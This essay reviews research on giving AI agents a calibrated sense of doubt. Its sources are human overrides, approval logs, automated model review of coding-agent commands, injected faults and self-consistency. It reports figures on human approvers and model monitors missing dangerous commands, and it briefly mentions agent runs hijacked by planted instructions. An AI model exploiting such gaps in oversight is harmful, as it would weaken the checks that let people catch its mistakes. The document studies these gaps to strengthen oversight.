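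Some interventions corrected mistakes, such as a click on the wrong element or an endless loop. Others enforced preferences, including some, such as a brand of toothpaste, that users thought to mention only when they saw the agent going against them. Users also took over when the agent struggled with captchas and drop-down menus, or stopped it as a precaution. A model trained on all of these learns to predict when people want to be involved. This helps in deciding when to ask about preferences, but its predictions would overstate the chance that the agent has made an error.

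People also differed in how they supervised. Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and traded control back and forth.
- Collaborative users made short corrections earlier in the task and handed control back.
- Hands-off users let the agent run.

The same mistake can therefore get a different label depending on who is watching. The hands-off group never intervened, so Guo and colleagues dropped it from the training and test data. Keeping it would have labeled every mistake in those runs as acceptable. Dropping it means that the scores describe only users who intervene, and the trained model would probably interrupt hands-off users more than they want. Users also had up to three attempts at each task and chose which one to submit, so some of the worst runs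 may be missing.

The test data had 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Interventions caught | False alarms | F1 on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expects an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always expects one | 14.7% | 37 | 214 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 8 | 8 | 0.302 |
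| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with two examples | 64.1% | 21 | 74 | 0.318 |

Gemma, the best of the trained models, correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions but also raised 8 false alarms, so it was no more accurate than a predictor that never expects an intervention. Training reduced the number of steps it flagged from 221 of 251 to 16. Gemini got a slightly higher F1 without any training on the data.

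These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the labels, because a screenshot rarely shows which toothpaste the user wants.

Guo and colleagues also built an agent that asked only when the trained model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the original agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes.

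### How noisy the labels are

Suppose a database agent takes 1,000 steps and 5% of them are wrong. The developer catches 40% of the errors and also overrides 4% of the correct steps out of preference.

| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Good steps | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 58 overrides, about 34%, mark errors. Another 30 errors, or 3% of all steps, were not overridden, so they are labeled as correct in the training data. The override rate of 5.8% is close to the true error rate of 5%, so a developer who compared only these rates would think the labels were accurate.

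If the developer were equally observant about every kind of step, the damage would be limited. A step with probability *p* of being wrong would draw an override with probability

0.4*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.04 + 0.36*p*

The probability of an override rises with *p*, so a model that predicted overrides well would still rank the steps correctly by *p*. The developer could recover *p* by subtracting 0.04 from the predicted probability and dividing the result by 0.36.

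In practice, some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose an agent sometimes proposes deleting a scratch table. These deletions are wrong only 2% of the time but look frightening, so the developer stops 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the good ones, for an override rate of 31.2%. The agent also proposes commands that use an unlabelled address. Those are wrong 30% of the time, but because they look routine, the developer stops only 5% of the wrong ones and 1% of the good ones, for an override rate of 2.2%.

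A model trained on these overrides would assign the deletion 14 times as much doubt as the address, although the address is 15 times as likely to be wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the model would already predict overrides correctly. If the developer also rewarded the agent for avoiding overrides, it might learn to yield to any challenge.

### What an ask-or-continue label leaves out

Guo and colleagues trained their models to output one of two fixed markers, one for asking the user and one for continuing. Copying such labels can lose information even when every label is correct. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, study systems that hand some cases to a human expert. They prove that if each past case is labeled only "defer" or "don't defer", instead of recording whether the AI was right and whether the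 human was right, the labels can omit information needed to find the best rule for deferring.

In a simplified example, two companies each log 300 steps that look alike to the agent. They label a step "ask" if the agent was wrong and the developer was right, and "continue" otherwise. Each company labels 100 steps "ask". On the other 200, the agent was right at both companies, but the developer was right only at the first.

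Always asking would cut errors from 100 to none at the first company but raise them from 100 to 200 at the second. The labels are identical, so a model trained on them cannot distinguish the two companies.

The labels also don't record how burdensome it was to ask at the time. A model trained on daytime logs would keep asking at night, when the developer is asleep and it may be better to act. The probability it assigns to "ask" is the probability that someone would have stepped in under the conditions of the log. To set a new threshold for the night, the developer needs a separate estimate of the agent's chance of being wrong.

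### Modelling why people step in

Robotics researchers have tried to recover more from the same logs. When a person watches a robot and does nothing, this is weak evidence that the robot is doing well. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use this evidence with an explicit model of when people step in:

P(step in) = Φ(*V*<sub>own</sub> − *V*<sub>expected</sub> − *c*)

Here *V*<sub>own</sub> is the value of what the person would do, *V*<sub>expected</sub> is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and *c* is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

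Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a counter. If taking over would improve the result by 2 and the effort is 1, the person steps in with probability Φ(2 − 1), or 84%. If the jar is plastic, the improvement might be only 0.5, and the probability falls to 31%. If awkward controls raise the effort to 3, the person would step in only 16% of the time even for the glass jar, so their not stepping in is much weaker evidence that the robot was safe.

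The person must decide whether to override the robot before seeing its next action, so they rely on what they believe it will do. MILE learns both this belief and the robot's own behaviour from the log. The model can therefore represent an overseer who trusts the robot too much and lets bad actions pass.

In four simulated tasks, with 15 practice episodes, MILE matched or beat five other ways of learning from interventions. The simulated overseers intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave the method an advantage it may not have with real people.

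Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, wanted to spare the overseer from watching constantly. Their system learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from an expert's. When the behaviour has looked unlike an expert's for several steps in a row, the robot halts and asks the person whether it was going to fail. If the person says yes, they take over and steer the robot back to a state it can handle. If they say no, the system waits for a longer run of suspicious steps next time. If the person has to stop the robot unprompted, the system reacts sooner in future.

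Asking a person directly whether the robot will fail gives a better label than an unexplained override. The answer is still a prediction, because once the person takes over, nobody sees whether the robot would have failed. Someone must also keep watching for the system to learn about the failures it missed. The method suits slow tasks in which a robot can safely stop halfway.

### How closely people watch

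Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when needed.

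Many of these interruptions would make poor error labels. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are rough.

Approvals are probably even less informative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session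 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they were probably less careful than a developer with a live database would be. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them quickly from the start. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated reviewer. Even so, the figures fall far short of the attentiveness that the off-switch game requires of the human.

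They can be used in the database example. Suppose the developer stops 13.6% of bad commands and 3% of good ones. Then 5*b* is 0.68 and 9*g* is 0.27, so asking still helps, but by 0.41 instead of the original 5. If the developer stopped only 5% of bad commands, 5*b* would be 0.25, and the agent would do very slightly better not to ask.

In a Cursor post, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also observe that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to prevent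 careless approval.

Reviewers may also become less strict over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by agents in open-source projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains these changes, but they did not measure code quality, and some of the extra approvals may be due to better code from the agents.

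Sometimes the user can't make an informed decision about whether to approve an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script itself may contain dangerous commands.

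An approval recorded as human may be based largely on an agent's review. One engineer interviewed for *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, had agents read the code changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked their findings before posting. The platform recorded an ordinary human approval. A person who checks only what an agent found may miss whatever the agent missed, so a training set built from such records would contain some of the blind spots it was meant to correct.

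### Language models as overseers

Companies are now replacing some human approval with review by a model. In August 2026, Anthropic made model review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that model review is better than constantly asking users for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

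Automated reviewers can also avoid blocking too many ordinary actions. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 such actions by its employees' agents, a quick first check blocked 8.5%, and a slower second check brought this down to 0.4%.

Without this kind of tuning, language models tend to step in more often and earlier than people do. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had people and models act as teachers watching a simulated student solve brain teasers. The student's reasoning appeared a little at a time, and the teacher could interrupt once. Models interrupted in 94% of cases and people in 74%. On average, models interrupted 24% of the way through and people 74%. When the student would have reached the right answer alone, models still interrupted 72% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

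Much of this eagerness seems to come from judging unfinished work. When the teachers could see the whole solution and whether its answer was correct, the models never interrupted a student who was right, while people still interrupted 40% of the time, sometimes to offer praise. Tutoring differs from guarding a database, and the comparison used only 30 puzzles and 50 people. But CowCorpus shows a similar pattern on web tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 95 steps and users had intervened at 37.

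An agent trained on an untuned model's interventions would probably ask too early and too often, while one trained on the decisions of tired human approvers would ask too rarely. Mixing the two sets of labels wouldn't reliably cancel the biases, because the excess questions and the missed errors may fall on different steps.

Automated review also changes which human decisions are available to learn from. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Human approvals collected this way come disproportionately from sessions where something unusual was already happening.

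### Getting better labels

A developer can start by weighting each approval by how attentive the approver is. In the 1,000-step example, 5% of steps are wrong before review. If the developer catches 90% of errors, only 0.5% of the steps that pass are wrong. At a catch rate of 40%, 3.2% are wrong, and at 5%, 4.95% are wrong, so an approval is almost no evidence that a step is correct.

Planted test prompts like Anthropic's can measure the catch rate, and the log can record how many prompts the person had already answered. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long streaks of approvals and rotating reviewers. It may also help to collect more labels from plans, since users evidently push back on plans far more often than on single commands.

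Recording the reason for each override would separate the 20 errors in the example from the 38 preferences. The developer could use the errors to train the agent's estimate of its chance of failure, and the preferences to teach it what this user likes. But asking for reasons makes overriding more work, and in MILE's model this means people step in less. Guo and colleagues gathered their users' reasons after the task, which avoids the problem but relies on the users' memory.

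Neither measure finds the 30 errors that nobody overrode, so someone has to audit steps that passed. A random audit would find about one error per 31 steps checked. It takes less work to check steps where an automated reviewer disagrees with the person, as it did on 800 of the commands in Anthropic's test. This misses errors that neither caught, and there were 110 of those in that test, so part of the audit has to be random. The auditor also needs more time than the original approver had, and shouldn't know what the approver decided.

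If the audit includes overridden steps as well, it can estimate how often people stop good and bad steps of each kind. The developer can then convert a predicted override rate into a chance of error. For the unlabelled address, the calculation is (0.022 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.3, or 30%, which is the true figure. But when people rarely notice the error, a small mistake in the measured override rate can change the result a lot. If the measured rate were 1.8% instead of 2.2%, the same formula would give 20%. For errors this hard to see, the auditor's verdicts are probably better training labels.

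## Learning doubt from simulated faults

Overrides miss errors that nobody noticed, whereas a developer who plants errors knows where each one is. The developer takes a successful run, inserts a mistake at a chosen step, and labels that step as wrong. One successful run can supply many labelled failures without any customer losing data. But the agent learns to doubt the kinds of mistakes the developer plants, which may differ from the ones it makes itself.

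### Where to put the fault

| Place | In the database example | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | A line wrongly concludes that the address belongs to the disposable copy | To recheck a conclusion before acting on it |
| The action | The live address replaces the right one in the command | To notice afterwards that something went wrong |
| A tool's output | The tool that reads the settings file returns the wrong address | To check a tool's result against other evidence |
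| The environment | Someone swaps the two addresses in the file itself | To check the file before relying on it |

When a simulated fault changes an agent's action, the agent can notice it only from the result, which is too late if the damage is permanent. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven models on simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the agent wrote its first tool call, a program replaced one value with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London, and then let the call run. The agent rarely noticed from the result that something was off. The models solved 516 tasks without the fault and failed 286 of those with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

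The same experiment shows that a run can fail without a planted fault and succeed with one. In 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one faulty run, the models failed 569 of the clean runs and succeeded in 277 of the faulty ones. Labelling every clean run a success and every faulty run a failure would therefore get 39% of the labels wrong. Sometimes the fault never took effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs, partly because of how the test program handled its replies, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. A developer therefore needs to check that the fault happened and record the outcome separately.

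### Choosing the faults

One approach is to introduce errors from a list of known types. *FormalRx* (2026), which deals with translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check, used Claude Sonnet 4 to do this to 17,000 correct translations, producing 70,000 faulty versions. It then removed versions that didn't compile or that a second model judged not to contain the intended error, which left 52,521.

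Other methods start from the model being trained. *StructReward* (2026) takes the current model's correct answers and has a stronger model rewrite exactly one step, so the rest of each answer stays in the current model's style. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) instead instructs an agent to fail at a randomly chosen step, which gives control over whether errors come early or late. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model learns to write errors that fool a detector while the detector learns to catch them. The errors get subtler over time, but errors that are hard to detect aren't necessarily the ones agents often make.

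The developer must also avoid teaching the agent to make the simulated mistakes. Training a language model on a text normally makes it more likely to write that text, including any wrong steps. The usual remedy is loss masking, in which the model still reads the wrong step but is trained only to predict what comes after it, such as noticing the error and fixing it. A separate detector that only judges steps doesn't have this problem, because it never writes them.

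### Recognising planted errors but missing natural ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three small open models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models learned to multiply four-digit numbers and to solve four-by-four Sudokus, writing out each step. The researchers looked at the mistakes such models make and wrote a program to imitate them. For multiplication, the program could add or drop a carry, change one or two digits, or shift the answer by a small amount.

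A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four injected errors. In one example, the model had to add 9,872 and 86,380. A program replaced the correct answer, 96,252, with 106,252. The next line marked the mistake, and the line after gave the correct sum. Training masked the wrong line and taught the model to write the other two. Each model had a counterpart trained only on correct solutions.

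To test the trained model, the researchers cut off incorrect solutions just after the first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next line announced a mistake. Some errors came from the program, and others were natural errors made by the twin.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
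| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a move only requires looking for a broken rule, whereas checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. Recognition collapsed on Sudoku too, so the difficulty of checking can't fully explain the collapse.

Noticing an error often didn't lead to fixing it. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. The training raised the accuracy of final answers by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama, and not at all for gemma.

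The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may generalise better. The results may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers didn't count how often a model announced a mistake after a correct step. A model that announced a mistake after every step would score 100% on recognition.

### Why coverage was not enough

In multiplication, the program could produce nearly all the errors that the models really make. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions in which the twin had gone wrong, went back to just before each error, and had the program generate 10,000 errors at that point. At least one was identical to the natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for gemma. Gemma's recognition still fell from 83% to 20%, so missing errors probably don't explain its drop. Wu and colleagues didn't run this check for Sudoku, where Qwen2.5's recognition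 fell furthest.

This is a lenient test of coverage, because an error that the program produces only 3 times in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tries. How often the program produces the right error may matter more, though the evidence from two models is weak. The program had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact natural error in 70% of Qwen2.5's solutions but 30% of gemma's, and only Qwen2.5 kept most of its recognition.

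Coverage also doesn't account for where the errors occur. The program inserted them at random steps, most of which a competent model could do correctly. A model can notice an error at such a step by working out the step itself and comparing the answers. Natural errors occur at steps the model tends to get wrong, so it may make the same mistake when it checks and see no difference.

This would also explain why the models Wu and colleagues studied often repeated the same wrong step when they flagged a mistake but failed to correct it. Wu and colleagues too attribute this to the mismatch between injected errors and the models' own context-dependent errors, but leave the exact mechanism open. More elaborate ways of choosing where to inject errors didn't help, so changing their placement may not fix the problem.

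The database example shows how full coverage can be useless. Suppose the agent always picks the right address when the settings file labels the addresses, and sometimes picks the wrong one when it doesn't. A developer swaps the addresses in 1,000 good runs, 950 of which have labelled files. The agent learns to compare each address with its label and catches the 950 faults in labelled files. But all of its natural errors involve unlabelled addresses, so it catches none of them, even though it trained on the same mistake.

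### The same gap in software

Researchers who build bug detectors, models that predict whether a piece of code contains a bug, ran into this problem earlier. Real bugs are scarce, so they created training examples by inserting bugs into correct code, for example by swapping one variable for another. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that these detectors were often more than 90% accurate on inserted bugs, but that fewer than 10% of their warnings on real code were right.

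He and colleagues traced the fall to two causes, using a detector for wrongly used variables. When they replaced the inserted bugs in the test with real ones, recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56 percentage points and precision (the share of warnings that are right) fell by 7 points. When they then added a realistic amount of correct code, precision fell to 3%. The second fall came from base rates, because the detector had trained on equal numbers of buggy and correct functions. It would have happened even if the inserted bugs had been perfectly realistic.

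To correct this, they trained the detector in two phases, first on about 147,000 functions with inserted bugs and the same number of correct ones, then on 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. The test set had 336 real bugs among nearly 62,000 functions. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Training | Functions flagged | Real bugs among them |
|---|---|---|
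| Inserted bugs only | about 3,470 | 119 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 |
| Both, mixed together | about 1,430 | 81 |
| Two phases, with inserted bugs in both | 59 | 21 |
| Two phases, with real bugs in the second | 71 | 46 |

There were too few real bugs to learn from alone, and in the mixed training the inserted bugs far outnumbered them. The versions in the last two rows trained on the same proportion of buggy code, so comparing them shows what the real bugs added. Using real bugs in the second phase more than doubled the number of bugs found, with only 12 more warnings.

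The repaired detector still missed 290 of the 336 bugs. An agent with this kind of doubt signal would be worth listening to when it asked for help, but its not asking would be little evidence that the code was correct. The tradeoff was better for another type of bug, wrong operators such as "less than" in place of "greater than", where precision rose from 10% to 52% while recall fell only from 49% to 44%.

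He and colleagues also scanned open-source projects not used in training. They manually checked 100 warnings about wrongly used variables and found 50 bugs, 10 lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. This is close to the precision in their own test, so a test built from real bugs at a realistic rate predicted how the detector would do in use.

Later work found that a detector's score also depends on how the inserted bugs were made. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model insert bugs only into the statements with the lowest attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each part of its input. Detectors missed these bugs at a rate up to 40.53% higher than for bugs from two other generators. A developer who tests on only one kind of injected fault could easily get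 an inflated score.

### Better results with robots

The most favourable evidence comes from robotics. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) turned successful robot runs into a balanced set of more than 36,000 successes and failures. In a simulator, they altered the robot's movements so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object or picked up the wrong one. They couldn't alter the movements in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instructions. A recording of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failure if the instruction asks for a plate. They also made faulty plans by removing steps, changing their order or naming the wrong object.

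Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples, uses instructions and images to check whether a plan makes sense and whether each step succeeded. The table shows its accuracy on three real-robot benchmarks it wasn't trained on.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated failures only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
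| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures alone helped on one benchmark and hurt on another, but combining them with altered recordings helped on all three benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from more examples, since accuracy also rose steadily with the size of the training set.

These benchmarks are only a partial test of natural failures. People staged the failures in RoboFail by steering the robot. In UR5-Fail, the failed actions come from a robot working by itself, but Pacaud and colleagues made the faulty plans with the same method they used for the training data. When judging whether actions in UR5-Fail had succeeded, Guardian scored 77%, the same as GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training.

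Trials on a physical robot are more convincing. The robot had to put food in a box, arrange fruit on plates and stack cups. In half of the attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while it worked. When a checking model flagged a failure, the robot received an explanation of the failure and could retry up to three times.

| Checking model | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
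| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Without the training, the checker made the robot succeed less often in undisturbed attempts, much as the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* made some agents less successful. Guardian helped in both conditions. The second row also allowed retries, so Guardian's advantage over it comes from better judgement and explanations, not just from extra attempts.

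### When simulation alone misleads

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) created examples of failure by pairing recordings of robots with the wrong instructions. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained on simulated recordings, was about 90% accurate on other recordings from the same simulator. It also caught 89% of failures from a second simulator, but that test contained no successes, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

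Grislain and colleagues then tested it on 138 successes and 138 failures built from recordings of real robots. Accuracy rose from 51% before training to 62%, but recall fell from 0.75 to 0.32. They attribute the drop in recall to trouble recognising failures, but success is the positive class in their data, so recall is the share of successes recognised. The counts below follow from their published scores with two cameras.

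| Data for the final training stage | Successes recognised, of 138 | Failures caught, of 138 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 103 | 39 | 51% |
| Simulated | 44 | 127 | 62% |
| Simulated and real | 71 | 118 | 68% |
| Real | 96 | 109 | 74% |

Before training, the model classified most runs as successes. After training on simulation alone, it classified 80% of runs as failures, including 94 of the 138 that had gone well. A robot that used this model to decide when to stop would constantly ask for help. Training the last stage on real recordings removed much of the bias, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model with no failure training, was still slightly more accurate, at 75%.

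The failures in this test were also artificial, made by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instructions. The results therefore show that moving from simulated to real images can make a doubt signal less reliable even when the type of fault stays the same. Natural failures might reduce its reliability further.

### What makes a fault carry over

These studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them gives only rough guidance. Training on real material seems to help a great deal, even when there is little of it. He and colleagues needed only hundreds of real bugs, and Guardian's real recordings contained no real failures. A developer who has no natural failures yet could start by injecting faults into runs from live use rather than a test environment, or by using failures from weaker versions of the agent.

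It also seems to matter whether the agent can check the step against something other than its own judgement. A camera can show that a gripper is open, and the gripper looks the same whether a programmer or a faulty motor kept it open. Wu and colleagues took their idea from a similar case, in which engineers trained a self-driving system on views from a randomly shifted camera so that it would learn to steer back into its lane. The road looks much the same from an off-centre car however the car got there. A small model rereading its own arithmetic, by contrast, can check it only with the ability that produced the error.

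Guardian's results by type of failure fit this explanation. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Pacaud and colleagues also found that in 68% to 93% of its mistakes on the three real-robot benchmarks, Guardian had first misdescribed the images, so its reasoning started from wrong facts.

This suggests pairing the injected faults with a way for the database agent to check the address. If the agent can count the customers in a database before wiping it, a swapped address will look wrong whether the developer or the agent swapped it. Without such a check, the agent may learn only to recognise the developer's swaps.

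### Checks before relying on the signal

A builder should keep some natural errors out of training and test on them separately. Wu and colleagues' procedure is easy to copy. They cut each run off just after its first natural error, checked whether the agent noticed, and compared the result with its score on injected errors. The builder should also count alarms on correct steps, which they did not do. A sample of 100 natural errors would be enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate from 94% to 8%, though an estimate near 50% would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. The test runs should come from projects absent from training, as in He and colleagues' study, because otherwise the agent may do well by recognising familiar code.

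Simulated errors should also appear where the agent's own errors would. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) puts the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. In its simplest example, the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" when the user writes it, but not when it appears in the model's own answer. An agent that spots errors in other people's messages may therefore overlook its own. The benchmark has two sets of injected errors and one set of genuine model errors, so comparing results across them can show whether a score depends on the injection.

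Next, the builder can compare the injected errors with the natural ones. Pacaud and colleagues ran a robot on 92 simulated tasks, sorted three failures from each by type, and found a mix similar to that of their generated failures. But matching types isn't enough, as the swapped addresses showed. The builder should also compare the situations in which the errors occur, such as whether the file had labels, how hard the task was and how far the run had got. To do this, the builder can train a simple classifier to tell injected from natural errors using only the steps before the error. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the two kinds occur in different situations.

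The last test is whether the agent reacts to traces of the injection rather than to the fault. *AgentDrift* (2026) reports this risk in its own dataset of 12,536 agent runs, some of them hijacked by planted instructions. A single model wrote all the runs, so a detector could learn that model's style instead of the signs of a hijacking.

Frontier models can detect such traces. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' side of a conversation and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that went against its usual preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written. Anthropic's models were much better at detecting inserted reasoning when a different model had rephrased it.

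The test software introduced some of the clues by accident. In one set of coding runs, it added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when explaining its answers, and removing them changed how often it called the messages its own. Wang and colleagues also found that models almost never mentioned inserted text unless asked. A doubt signal could therefore depend on such clues without any sign of this in the agent's output.

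Sham edits can test whether an agent is reacting to traces of editing rather than to errors. The builder uses the fault-injection tool to reword a correct step without changing its meaning, then checks whether the agent's doubt rises. Suppose the agent flags 5% of untouched correct steps, 60% of sham edits and 90% of injected faults. Of the 85-point difference between untouched steps and injected faults, 55 points come from the editing alone. Adding sham edits to the training data, labelled as correct, should help, because traces of editing would then no longer predict an error.

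## Learning doubt from the model's agreement with itself

A developer can ask the model the same question several times and use how often its answers agree as the training label. This doesn't require anyone to design faults to plant or to watch the agent and override it. Suppose the database agent is asked eight times which database an address belongs to, and it answers the disposable copy five times and the live database three times. The agent is evidently unsure, and the developer can see this without knowing the right answer. But the label measures only how stable the answer is, so an agent that makes the same mistake eight times gets the same label as one that is right eight times.

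### From repeated answers to a stated confidence

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Give each answer a confidence equal to its group's share of the samples.
4. Train the model to state that confidence after answering only once.

After training, the agent no longer has to answer every question eight times, which saves money. Grouping matching answers is simple when they are numbers. It is harder when they are commands, because two commands can look different and wipe the same database. The developer should compare the database addresses and ignore the wording.

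Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, weight each sampled answer by the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. If the five samples for the disposable copy have a weight of 0.6 each and the three for the live database have 0.9 each, the confidence in "disposable" falls from 63% (5/8) to 53% (3.0/5.7).

Three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained on questions from nine datasets, then tested on six, three of which were new to the models. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and test dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.137 to 0.038. AUROC rose in 13 combinations and fell in 5.

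Some of the biggest improvements came from correcting the overall level of confidence. On a counting task, Qwen2.5-7B started with an ECE of 0.724, equal to its accuracy, which is the result a model would get if its confidence were always near 0%. Training cut the ECE to 0.058. It also raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.81, so the model's confidence became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

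### Asking the model whether its answer is true

The weight that Huang and colleagues use, called P(True), is itself a doubt signal. It is the probability a model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. It requires one short question instead of several full answers. It can also separate two attempts that reach the same answer, one by sound reasoning and one by luck, whereas agreement gives both the same score.

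Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested P(True) on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. When they compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, P(True) was higher for the right answer in 62.3% of pairs. When they asked the models to rate each answer 0 or 1, the figure was 52.2%, although these ratings had the lowest calibration error of the four measures after rescaling. Similarly to the results for Hathidara's agents, confidence can reflect which questions are hard without distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one.

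A known fault of P(True) is that models tend to rate whatever answer they are shown as likely to be true. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, correct for this by also asking the model about alternative answers. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being true and each of four alternatives an 80% chance. In the simplest version of the correction, its confidence becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.8), or 22%. If it had given the alternatives 5% each, its confidence would be 82%.

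Hedna and colleagues use the corrected number as a training target while the model is in use. When the model's stated confidence is too far from the target, a small update moves it closer. The updates run mainly when the type of question seems to have changed. They tested this on 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The last column, calculated from the model's accuracy, shows the Brier score it would get if it always stated its overall success rate as its confidence.

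| Model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after | Brier score after | Brier score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

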